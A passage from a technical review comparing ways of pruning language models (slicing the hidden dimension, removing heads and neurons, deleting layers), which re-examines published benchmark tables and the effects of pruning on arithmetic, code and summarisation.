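| | 30% | 5.05 | 66.1 | 71.7 |

Larger models lose less accuracy. Ashkboos and colleagues write that all their models keep more than 90% of their performance at up to 30% slicing, but Llama-2-7B keeps only 84% with the better calibration set and only 89% after finetuning.

At 30% slicing, calibrating on Alpaca instead of WikiText-2 adds 5.6 to 7.2 points of accuracy. Calibration text matters more here than it did for Yun and colleagues' choice of layers, because it determines every direction that SliceGPT keeps at every sublayer. Alpaca's questions and answers also resemble the benchmarks more than WikiText-2's encyclopedia articles do. The perplexity figures have the opposite bias, since the calibration and test text both come from WikiText-2.

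Smaller implementation details also affect perplexity. Llama-2-7B at 30% slicing had a perplexity of 8.12 with 1,024 calibration samples and 8.64 with 128. Computing the eigenvectors at lower precision raised it further, to 10.41.

The model family makes a larger difference. At 30% slicing, perplexity rose by 48% in Llama-2-7B but by only 15% in OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model of similar size. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the Llama model are closer together, so it has fewer directions that are clearly minor. Newer Llama models fare worse still. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, reran SliceGPT with 128 WikiText-2 samples and compared it with a method of their own:

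| Model | Intact perplexity | SliceGPT, 20% | SliceGPT, 30% | IrekoGPT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.82 | 8.52 | 8.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 11.29 | 19.41 | 18.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 16.36 | 23.31 | 20.41 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 20.42 | 23.39 | 26.68 |

Perplexity triples in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that also tolerates layer removal much less well than Llama-2-7B.

IrekoGPT produces a single model whose hidden dimension the user can change while it is running. It keeps the full rotation matrices and drops as many of the last coordinates as the user wants. Moriello and colleagues calibrate on the streams of several widths at once, then adjust each value matrix by least squares to bring its output from a narrowed stream close to its output from the full one. In Llama-3.2-1B at 30%, the adjustment lowered perplexity from 23.3 to 20.4. This suggests that some of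 SliceGPT's damage is a mismatch between the narrowed stream and the matrices that take it as input, which can be corrected without gradient training. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the adjustment raised perplexity from 25.1 to 26.7.

### A formula for the damage

Xu, Alazraki and Mandic (2025), in *How Can Representation Dimension Dominate Structurally Pruned LLMs?*, propose that the hidden dimension alone determines how much a sliced model loses. If s is the fraction of the dimension removed, PPL₀ the original perplexity and PPL the new one, their rule is

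ln PPL₀ / ln PPL = 1 − s

A 25% cut would raise a model's perplexity from 8 to 16. This relationship between cut size and perplexity fit the WikiText-2 results well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini sliced with SliceGPT.

The derivation given for the rule doesn't support it. It assumes that the entropy of the model's output shrinks in proportion to the hidden dimension, and that perplexity is 2 to the power of this entropy. The log of perplexity would then be multiplied by 1 − s, so the cut would improve the model with a perplexity of 8 to 4.8. The rule is best read as a curve fitted to two models, and it predicts others poorly. For a 30% cut, it predicts a perplexity of 11.3 for Llama-2-7B (8.1 measured), 13.7 for Llama-3.1-8B (19.4 measured) and 30.1 for OPT-6.7B (12.5 measured).

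Xu and colleagues also fit a line to the logarithm of accuracy, which falls more than twice as steeply on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. Guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Easy and 50% on WinoGrande, which must explain part of that difference. The experiments vary only the hidden dimension, so they cannot show that it matters more than depth or the MLP's inner dimension.

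### Trimming channels by activation size

Trimming channels without a rotation adds no matrices to the model, so a 20% cut saves the full 20% of parameters. How well the pruned model works then depends on how well the channels are ranked. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) rank them by activation, meaning the size of the values that pass through them. They run 1,024 text samples through the model and record each channel's value after every normalisation step. They average its absolute value over the tokens of each sample, combine these averages by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and add up the scores from all layers. They then cut the lowest-scoring channels from every matrix. The method needs no gradients, but they designed it for models that are retrained afterwards.

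Hong and Kim (2026), in *Diet Your LLM*, use activations to choose which channels to remove, without retraining the model. For each of seven benchmarks, they run 100 training questions through the model and average the absolute output of the MLP sublayers in each channel. They mark the channels with the lowest averages on each benchmark, then remove those marked most often. RMSNorm then averages over fewer entries, so removing 20% of the channels shrinks every normalised value by about 11%. To compensate, they scale up the matrices that take the residual stream as input.

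They compared their method, DIET, with SliceGPT and with ranking channels by the size of their weights. Guessing would score about 36%:

| Model | Cut | Intact accuracy (%) | DIET | SliceGPT | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 10% | 64.0 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 20% | 64.0 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 10% | 72.5 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 20% | 72.5 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

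DIET's lead at 20% on the smaller model comes entirely from BoolQ, where it scored 63.3% and SliceGPT 38.4%. About 62% of the answers in that test are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about the same as DIET, and one that always answered "no" would score about the same as SliceGPT. SliceGPT did slightly better on the other six tests. On the 9B model the three methods are almost level, including weight size, which resembles the baseline that Ashkboos and colleagues abandoned. The ranking matters in some models, but no method here avoids a large loss from a 20% cut.

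### Removing heads and neurons instead

Width pruning can also leave the hidden dimension unchanged. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) automatically traces which parts of a network are useless without each other and treats each such set as a group. An MLP neuron, for example, has a row or column in each of the gate, up and down matrices, and removing only one of these would leave the others misaligned. To score a group, the method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the prediction loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, and combines the results. It computes these gradients on a calibration set of only ten passages of 128 tokens each.

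Only one of LLM-Pruner's two main modes shrinks the hidden dimension. "Block" mode removes attention heads and MLP neurons, so the residual stream keeps its full length. "Channel" mode removes entries of the residual stream, which shrinks every matrix, including the embedding. The code from Ma and colleagues also has a layer-wise option that keeps a chosen number of layers. Most of the paper's results use Block mode, so comparisons that use LLM-Pruner to represent width pruning usually test the removal of heads and neurons, not a smaller hidden dimension.

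The difference is large. Ma and colleagues removed about 20% of the parameters from two models without retraining, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven question sets:

| What they removed | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy (%) | LLaMA-13B perplexity | LLaMA-13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 | 63.3 | 11.6 | 65.0 |
| Heads and neurons, lowest scores | 19.1 | 56.7 | 16.0 | 61.8 |
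| Heads and neurons, at random | 27.5 | 52.7 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Hidden dimension, lowest scores | 74.6 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 50.3 |

Removing heads and neurons at random did less damage than removing carefully chosen channels. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the uneven importance of layers. Their block mode, which removes heads and neurons, leaves the first few and last few layers intact, whereas cutting the hidden dimension affects every layer. This explanation fits the evidence from layer removal, where the first and last layers usually matter most. But the two methods differ in both the kind of part removed and the layers affected. Removing heads and neurons from every layer would show how much of the gap comes from leaving the first and last layers intact.

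Later methods lose less accuracy from this kind of cut. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SlimLLM*, also removed 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters by cutting heads and neurons, and accuracy on the same seven datasets fell only from 63.3% to 61.2%. They cut more from layers that change the residual stream little, and corrected each sublayer's output with a simple linear fit. *All-in-One Tuning and Structural Pruning for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2024) likewise does not reduce the hidden dimension, so that the residual connections stay consistent from layer to layer.

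### Why the hidden dimension may be hard to cut

The most direct explanation is that all layers share the residual stream, so a channel is safe to delete only if no layer depends on it, whereas a neuron matters only to its own layer. The poor performance of LLM-Pruner's Channel mode supports this, as does the finding by Ashkboos and colleagues that the stream's main directions change with depth. On the Gemma-2 models, however, SliceGPT did not clearly beat methods that delete the same channels in every layer, even though it chooses new directions at each sublayer, so the shared set of channels is probably not the whole problem.

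Directions with low variance may also carry information that later layers need, as in the two-token example. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this on GPT-2, a small model with a hidden dimension of 768, by projecting the stream in the middle layers onto its largest principal components:

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
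| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

The last 0.1% of the variance evidently matters a great deal. But it is spread over two thirds of the dimensions, so removing it is a much deeper cut than SliceGPT's 20 to 30%. The experiment shows that the share of variance kept predicts the damage poorly, but it does not show that small cuts must be harmful.

Salfati's explanation is less convincing. He defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, and measures sensitivity by adding a little noise along each direction. Sensitivity was about equal in all 768 directions, so he concludes that importance is spread widely and no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity is equal, importance by this definition is proportional to variance, which is highly concentrated in a few directions. The measure must be missing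 something, perhaps because adding a little noise along a direction affects the model differently from deleting it.

A third possibility is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as "this word is a French name", that the network represents as a direction in the stream. Llama-2-7B has room for only 4096 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they interfere only slightly. If the model uses such directions, no coordinate is empty, and removing any coordinate makes many features interfere more. For random directions, a 30% cut would raise the typical overlap by about a fifth, to 0.019. This would explain why losses begin with small cuts and grow steadily.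 The evidence is indirect, because although the large number of MLP neurons per stream dimension could make it useful for features to share dimensions, none of these pruning experiments identifies features or measures their overlap.

Finally, a few dimensions carry very large values. In GPT-2, Salfati found that two of the 768 principal directions account for 90% of the stream's variance after block 3. Deleting such a dimension would change the length of the stream, and so the scale of everything RMSNorm outputs. This could explain why some simple rankings fail after only a few deletions, since a channel can have small weights in a given matrix and still carry large values. These dimensions also mean that the share of variance kept can stay high when most of the other directions have been removed. Researchers disagree about how much they matter for pruning. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured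 Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) cites Wanda and OWL, two methods for removing individual weights that treat large activations as a sign of importance, but argues that their role is smaller than researchers had assumed. For the hidden dimension, large values are more a reason to choose channels carefully than a reason to expect every cut to do serious damage, because PCA and activation rankings both keep the largest dimensions automatically.

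## Layers against hidden dimension in models that are not retrained

Men and colleagues drew their conclusion about depth and width from a comparison of four pruning methods. One deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence (BI), and another, LaCo, merges layers. LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT keep every layer and narrow it. Each method took 22 to 27% of the parameters out of four models, with no retraining. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks:

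| Model | Intact | Layers deleted by BI | LaCo | LLM-Pruner | SliceGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.78 | 41.24 | 38.41 | 34.78 | 32.84 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.14 | 50.53 | 47.62 | 38.97 | 34.85 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 57.67 | 49.08 | 42.93 | 41.76 | 26.23 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 62.31 | 54.43 | 53.43 | 39.20 | 25.23 |

Both ways of shortening beat both ways of narrowing in all four models, so Men and colleagues inferred that the models have more redundancy in depth. Their tentative explanation is that removing any single deep layer changes the output so little that it is hard to tell which smaller parts matter. If so, narrowing may have done worse because removable heads, neurons and dimensions are hard to find, not because there are few of them. The inference also depends on which tests account for the lead and on what the two width methods cut.

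### Which tests produce the lead

On Llama-2-7B, deleting layers by BI beats LLM-Pruner by 6.5 points on average, or 84 points summed over the 13 tests. The lead is very uneven:

| Test | Intact | Layers deleted by BI | LLM-Pruner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 23.3 | +20.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 55.2 | +19.5 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 50.0 | 52.5 | 36.5 | +15.9 |
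| C3 (Chinese reading) | 43.6 | 39.6 | 25.6 | +14.0 |
| RACE-Middle (reading exams) | 34.2 | 35.2 | 22.4 | +12.8 |
| RACE-High (reading exams) | 35.7 | 32.3 | 22.6 | +9.7 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 32.9 | 32.3 | 25.3 | +7.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6 | 48.0 | 42.5 | +5.5 |
| CHID (Chinese idioms) | 41.7 | 24.7 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| CMNLI (Chinese inference) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 34.3 | −1.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 56.5 | −3.4 |
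| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.9 | 66.4 | 71.2 | −4.8 |
| XSum (summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 11.5 | −10.8 |

Five exam and reading tests (MMLU, CMMLU, C3 and the two RACE sets) account for 64 of the 84 points, and for 132 of 150 on the 13B model. On MMLU, CMMLU and RACE, where guessing scores 25%, the 7B model narrowed by LLM-Pruner does no better than guessing, while the shortened model stays close to the intact one. This is the best evidence in the table for redundancy in depth, but it is limited to exam and reading tests. The narrowed model did better on five other tests, although one of them, CMNLI, is uninformative because even the intact model scores 33% on a choice among three answers.

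The WSC result is also uninformative, because the intact models all score exactly 50 and so had no measurable ability for pruning to damage. LLM-Pruner scores 36.54, and SliceGPT gets the same score in all four models. Some intact models score 63.46 when they generate their answers to the same questions, and the two figures add up to exactly 100. The models with these two scores most likely give the same answer to every question and differ only in which answer they give.

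XSum seems to favour width, but that result is less general than it looks. Deleting nine layers ruined Llama-2-7B's summaries, but LaCo's merged model, which has just as few layers, still did better than either narrowed model. On Llama-2-13B, deleting layers by BI left the score at 17.6, close to LLM-Pruner's 19.2. The collapse therefore seems to come from deleting those nine layers from the 7B model, and not from shortening as such. (Men and colleagues write that C3 also fell to nearly zero, but their own table has it at 39.6.)

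In the LaCo experiments, Yang and colleagues also scored WSC by having the models generate answers, but Men and colleagues left out these scores. The intact Llama-2-7B scored 38.5 and the model with merged layers scored 25.0, while the models narrowed with SliceGPT and LLM-Pruner scored 19.2 and 1.0. Narrowing a model therefore does not reliably preserve its ability to generate an answer.

### What the width methods cut

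Men and colleagues describe both LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT as reducing the embedding dimension, another name for the hidden dimension. SliceGPT does reduce it, but LLM-Pruner in its usual mode removes heads and neurons instead.

Judging by the scores, Yang and colleagues must have used LLM-Pruner to remove heads and neurons, not to cut the hidden dimension. Llama-2-7B still scored 56.5% on HellaSwag and 71.2% on PIQA after their 27% cut. When Ma and colleagues cut the hidden dimension of the similar LLaMA-7B by only 20%, the scores fell to 41.4% and 62.7%. Removing heads and neurons is the norm, as *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) notes that width pruning mostly narrows only the dimensions inside a layer, so the layer's input and output keep their size.

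That leaves SliceGPT as the only test of the hidden dimension, and comparing methods at equal parameter counts puts it at a disadvantage. SliceGPT adds matrices to the residual connections, so removing 26.4% of Llama-2-7B's parameters requires cutting the hidden dimension by about a third. Some of SliceGPT's deficit is therefore due to the added matrices rather than the smaller hidden dimension.

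Its poor results on the Baichuan models seem more likely to come from a fault in the calibration or the code than from a complete lack of redundancy in their hidden dimension. After a 22% cut, Baichuan2-7B scored 25.3% on HellaSwag and 50.3% on PIQA, about what random guessing would score, whereas Llama-2-7B scored 50.3% and 66.2% after a larger cut.

The scores also come from two laboratories, because Men and colleagues measured the intact models and their own method but copied the other three methods' scores from Yang and colleagues. The two set-ups give different scores even for unpruned models. Llama-2-7B scores 37.5 on WSC in one and 50.0 in the other, and Llama-2-13B scores 71.5 and 82.4 on BoolQ. Men and colleagues also copied LaCo's PIQA score on the 13B model as 63.20 instead of 74.27, which lowers LaCo's average by 0.9 points.

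None of this changes the ranking of the methods. Without WSC and BoolQ, the lead over LLM-Pruner on Llama-2-7B is still 4.4 points. But the table mainly compares deleting layers with deleting heads and neurons, on a set of tests weighted heavily toward exams.

### Comparisons on the width methods' own benchmarks

In an appendix, Men and colleagues repeated the comparison with the models, benchmarks and pruning ratios from the two width papers. Layer deletion's lead over LLM-Pruner nearly disappeared. LLaMA-7B averaged 58.12% on seven tests after losing 21.9% of its layers, and 56.82% after LLM-Pruner removed 20% of its parameters by cutting heads and neurons. With 20% removed from LLaMA-13B, the averages were 61.98% for layer deletion and 61.79% for LLM-Pruner.

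BoolQ accounts for almost all of the remaining difference between the two methods. Without it, the averages are 56.4% for both methods on the 7B model, and 60.9% and 60.8% on the 13B model. The seven tests don't include a general exam like MMLU, the test on which LLM-Pruner had lost the most ground.

Refining the width method can reverse the result. After a 20% cut to LLaMA-7B, the later width method SlimLLM scored three points higher on the same seven tests than deleting layers by BI. A gap of a few points can therefore come from the quality of the method. Because there are also better ways to choose layers than BI, this result doesn't show that width is the better place to cut.

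On the same seven tests, the original claim has much stronger support when deleting layers is compared with cutting the hidden dimension. Deleting layers beats LLM-Pruner's 20% cut of the hidden dimension by about 12 points in both models, but LLM-Pruner chooses dimensions crudely, and SliceGPT is a fairer comparison.

The appendix contains mistakes in its SliceGPT scores. The row for Llama-2-7B at 20% slicing gives an average of 63.45%, which is the 13B model's score, and the rows at 25% and 30% also mix in 13B figures. These mistakes made SliceGPT look better than the results that Men and colleagues meant to copy. The table below uses the scores that Ashkboos and colleagues published for both of their calibration texts. The sizes, in billions of parameters, follow from the matrix shapes:

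| Model and nominal cut | Sliced size | SliceGPT, WikiText-2 (%) | SliceGPT, Alpaca (%) | Size with layers deleted | Layers deleted by BI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 20% | 6.1 | 58.2 | 63.7 | 5.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, 25% | 5.7 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 5.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 30% | 5.2 | 51.5 | 57.9 | 4.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, 20% | 11.8 | 63.5 | 67.4 | 10.5 | 67.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, 25% | 10.9 | 58.9 | 65.4 | 9.8 | 65.6 |
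| Llama-2-13B, 30% | 10.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 9.2 | 62.6 |

Whether deleting layers or SliceGPT does better depends on the text used to calibrate SliceGPT. Deleting layers beats SliceGPT in every comparison when SliceGPT is calibrated on WikiText-2. When it is calibrated on Alpaca, SliceGPT is ahead in two of the 7B comparisons, and the rest are close to ties.

The rows compare models of different sizes, however. The 7B model with 30% slicing has 5.2 billion parameters and scores 57.9%, while the model with seven layers deleted has 5.3 billion and scores 60.9%. On the 13B model, deleting ten layers gives a slightly smaller model than 30% slicing and a higher score, 65.6% against 62.3%. At about equal size, deleting layers therefore scores about three points higher than slicing, even when slicing uses the better calibration data. When slicing is calibrated on WikiText-2, the difference is nine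 or ten points.

This lead may not extend to larger models. In the appendix rows for Llama-2-70B with layers deleted, the PIQA and ARC-Easy scores are identical, so one column must be a copy of the other. Scores on the three remaining tests average 66.2% with a quarter of the layers deleted. A model of similar size with 30% slicing averages 67.2% with Alpaca calibration and 61.6% with WikiText-2. The copying error makes the 70B figures less reliable than the others, but they show no clear advantage for deleting layers.

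### A later comparison in favour of removing layers

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* compared its layer-removal method with three width-pruning methods, LLM-Pruner, FLAP and Wanda-sp, on Llama-2-7B. The layer-removal method gave lower perplexity at every size on PTB, a collection of newspaper text. With twelve layers removed and 4.3 billion parameters left, its perplexity was 105.

Much of that success comes from how the layers are chosen. The method runs 8,000 randomly shortened versions of the model, measures their perplexity and trains a small network to predict the perplexity of other combinations. It then removes the layers that contribute least. Simpler ways of choosing twelve layers to remove gave a PTB perplexity of 135 with SLEB, 295 with BI (the score that Men and colleagues used) and 487 with Shortened LLaMA. Removing carefully chosen layers preserves text prediction better than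 these width methods do, but this may not be true when the layers are chosen by BI.

All three of those width methods keep the hidden dimension at full size. The paper also tests SliceGPT, which it groups with the depth methods, and SliceGPT performs very badly. With about 6.1 billion parameters left, the sliced Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 108 on WikiText-2, compared with 17 after deleting three layers by BI. Ashkboos and colleagues reported 6.6 for a 20% slice of the same model. The two papers measure perplexity differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

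The calibration set probably does. To keep the comparison even, every method in the paper used the same ten passages of at most 128 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books. These yield at most 1,280 residual-stream vectors, which span at most 1,280 of the 4,096 dimensions. At least 2,816 directions therefore have an eigenvalue of zero, and principal component analysis cannot rank them against each other. A 20% slice deletes 819 directions, all from this group. By contrast, Ashkboos and colleagues calibrated on about 2.1 million tokens.

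The two papers share four tests (PIQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), and their averages for the intact model agree to within 0.2 points, at about 69%. This makes it possible to see how much the calibration matters. Guessing would score 31%:

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Accuracy at 6.1B parameters (%) | Accuracy at 5.3–5.5B parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SliceGPT, ten short BookCorpus passages | 49.1 | 41.7 |
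| SliceGPT, WikiText-2 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SliceGPT, Alpaca | 63.2 | 57.5 |
| Layers deleted by BI | 65.3 | 58.4 |
| Layers deleted by SLEB | 64.9 | 61.5 |

At 6.1 billion parameters, proper calibration shrinks the gap between slicing and BI-based layer deletion from 16 points to 2. Calibrating on ten short passages puts slicing at a disadvantage, because slicing has to estimate 4096 directions, while layer deletion only has to rank a few dozen layers. In the last column, some of the shortened models' lead comes from their slightly higher parameter count, 5.5 billion against 5.3 billion for the sliced models.

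The comparison also depends on the model. When Llama-3-8B is cut to about 6.1 billion parameters, even this badly calibrated SliceGPT does as well as deleting nine layers by BI. Both average 36% on eight tests, only a little above guessing. Deleting nine layers with SLEB gives an average of 45%.

### Later comparisons in favour of width

*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* removed parts of the language model inside three systems that answer questions about images. It removed layers by BI, or removed heads and MLP neurons by a gradient score like LLM-Pruner's. The figures are the share of the intact system's average score that remained without retraining:

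| System | 15% cut: narrowed | 15% cut: layers removed | 30% cut: narrowed | 30% cut: layers removed | 45% cut: narrowed | 45% cut: layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 90.9% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 94.7% | 90.5% | 73.7% | 57.4% | 40.5% | 34.2% |
| Bunny-3B | 90.9% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 69.0% | 47.4% | 46.0% |

Narrowing the hidden dimension did better than removing layers in every case for cuts of up to 30%, but the margins varied widely. The width method needed little calibration data. With a 15% cut, LLaVA's score stopped improving at about 15 examples.

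The gap is widest on the three tests that ask for free-form answers. For Bunny at 15%, the shortened model scored 31.5% lower than the narrowed one on those tests, although the narrowed model's average over all the tests was only about 2% higher. The shortened model did better on four of the other six tests, including science questions and a broad exam called MMMU. Similarly, deleting layers by BI in Llama-2-7B preserved exam scores but ruined summaries.

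The paper also reports that removing layers especially harms reasoning, citing a 12.9-point gap on AI2D, a test about diagrams. That figure is mistakenly based on Bunny's score from the neighbouring science test, and the correct gap is 3.0 points (55.7 against 52.7). LLaVA does show a 13.3-point gap on AI2D, so the claim has some support, but mainly from one of the three systems.

LLaVA's language model is Vicuna-v1.5, a finetuned version of Llama 2, so the architecture can't explain why pruning width works better here while pruning depth works better in the comparison by Men and colleagues. Images may be part of the reason. Narrowing LLaVA by 15% lowered its average score from 53.7 to 48.8 with images but only from 40.3 to 38.9 with text alone, which suggests that light pruning mainly disturbs the connection between images and text. The shortened models were not tested on text alone, so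 it is unclear how much of their larger loss is a loss of language ability.

The most extreme result in favour of width pruning comes from robot control. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) compares removing layers with removing heads and channels in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Before any retraining, versions of OpenVLA-OFT with layers removed never completed a task at any of the three sizes tested. A version cut by 45% through removing heads and channels still succeeded 54.4% of the time. Each movement changes what the robot sees next, so small errors can build up, as they can when a language model writes a long answer.

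At matched sizes, the shortened robot models ran 1.31 to 1.66 times as fast as the originals, while the narrowed ones ran only 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast. A narrowed model would have to lose more parameters to match a shortened model's speed, so comparing them at equal speed would favour removing layers more than comparing them at equal size.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Deleting layers by BI does best on exams where the model only ranks given answers, and often does badly when the model must write its own. A benchmark average will therefore favour pruning layers over pruning hidden dimensions if it leans towards exams, and the reverse if it has more free-form tasks. Perplexity measures a different ability, and the comparison in which pruning layers gave better perplexity removed layers chosen to keep perplexity low.

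That suggests the pruning method is another cause. The study of image models chose layers by BI. When twelve layers were removed from Llama-2-7B, BI gave almost three times the PTB perplexity of the best search. A better choice of layers might have narrowed or closed the gap. The poor results for the hidden dimension, meanwhile, come partly from LLM-Pruner's crude selection and from giving SliceGPT too little calibration data. With better calibration, cutting the hidden dimension degrades the 7B and 13B models only moderately more than deleting layers does.

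How the two approaches compare also depends on how much is pruned. In the image models, pruning width is clearly better at 30%, but at 45% both approaches lose more than half the original score and neither is consistently better. In the robot models, one approach still has some success at 45% and the other has none. There is no single pruning ratio at which the ranking reverses across models and tasks.

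Asking whether depth or width is more redundant may also be too simple. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B by a fixed total amount and varied how much of it came from depth. All five mixtures, which took 18% to 91% of the cut from depth, did better than cutting only depth or only width. The best took 36% from depth, and the second best took 53%. If cutting one direction always did less damage, the best plan would be to cut only in that direction. The result makes more sense if both directions contain some parts that can be removed with little damage, and each further cut in the same direction does more damage.

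## What layer removal does to arithmetic, code and long answers

Most results in favour of layer removal come from tests in which a model only ranks given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with tasks in which the model must write out a solution, and measured how much of the damage light retraining repairs on each. They removed about 25% of the layers from four instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

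They retrained each pruned model on answers its unpruned original generated for about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, an open collection of instructions. This needed only one GPU and worked much better than training on the answers that come with Dolci. For Llama with layers chosen by Block Influence (BI), the share of the score kept on written tasks rose from 32% to 63%.

The table gives the share of the unpruned score that each model kept after BI pruning and this retraining. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ask for short Python programs, and XSum asks for summaries:

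| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | MMLU (one of the seven) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Four written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 98% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 90% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 91% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 55% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 47% |

Every model kept more of its score on multiple choice than on written answers, but guessing inflates the multiple-choice column. A model that guessed would average 32% on the seven multiple-choice tests and close to zero on the written ones. Counting only the score above guessing, Llama kept about 83% on multiple choice and Qwen about 63%. On MMLU, Qwen fell from 74% to 40%, so it kept 31% of its score above guessing, about the same share as on GSM8K. The other three models still show a clear gap between MMLU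 and GSM8K after this correction.

Summarization mostly survived layer removal, but the damage depended on which layers were removed. Llama kept 98% of its XSum score when it lost two layers chosen by BI, but only 4% when it lost two from the end of the stack, even after retraining.

### Retraining on the test's own kind of problem

Shrestha and colleagues then gave the pruned models more favourable training for GSM8K. Each unpruned model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, and its pruned version trained on them with all parameters trainable. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% when unpruned, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. Bad training data may have held Mistral back, since only 43% of the unpruned model's solutions were correct. That explanation fits Llama and Qwen less well, because 86% and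 94% of their solutions were correct.

Retraining can recover more than these scores show. Llama did better with the broad Dolci prompts, reaching 60.1% on GSM8K. Mistral reached 28.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. With a million training responses, about ten times the usual number, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 29% to 48%. Its average over the four written tasks hardly moved, because MBPP+ and XSum got worse. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the size of the training set doesn't explain the gap. That holds for the average, but more training clearly helped on GSM8K, and they did not test where the gains stop.

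Removing fewer layers reduces performance much less. With three layers removed, Llama kept 80% of its score on the written tasks and ran 13% faster. With eight layers removed, it kept 63% and ran 30% faster.

### What one missing layer breaks

Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral without retraining. Deleting any of a few layers, which differed from model to model, sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+. In Llama and Qwen, deleting layers around the most damaging ones left the text fluent and no more repetitive than usual. Deleting Mistral's layer 24 made the model ramble on after giving a valid answer, but its scores held up.

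Fluent answers often contained wrong calculations. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, then gave 32 × 6 as 364.

One explanation for such failures is that small errors build up as the model writes. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are single digits. They checked only whether the correct digit had the highest probability as the first token of the answer. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so there are no earlier errors to build on. Deleting one layer near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, and the layers whose deletion did so were largely the same ones whose deletion hurt performance on GSM8K.

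They also compared this test with written answers to the same problems, using Qwen with seven layers removed:

| Qwen2.5-7B | First digit correct (%) | Written answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 96 | 80 |
| Pruned | 37 | 22 |
| Pruned and retrained | 74 | 59 |

Scores are 15 or 16 points lower at every stage when the model has to write the answer. This steady gap suggests that accumulating errors are not the main way pruning does damage, since they should have made the second column fall much further than the first. These answers are short, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors that accumulate over thousands of tokens.

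Removing layers also damages a basic coding skill, matching brackets. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with mismatched brackets, such as an index that opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. In a controlled test, the model had to supply the one closing bracket missing from each of 200 Python expressions. Qwen's accuracy fell from 85% to 40% with seven layers removed, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%. Choosing at random among the three kinds of bracket would score about 33%.

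Faulty arithmetic explains only part of the loss on GSM8K, however. Shrestha and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong answers from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors stayed level at 67 and 66. But the pruned model gives nearly seven times as many wrong answers, so out of every 100 GSM8K problems, logic errors rose from about 7 to 47, and errors involving arithmetic from under 2 to about 20. Most of the additional failures are therefore mistakes in setting up or reasoning through the problem.

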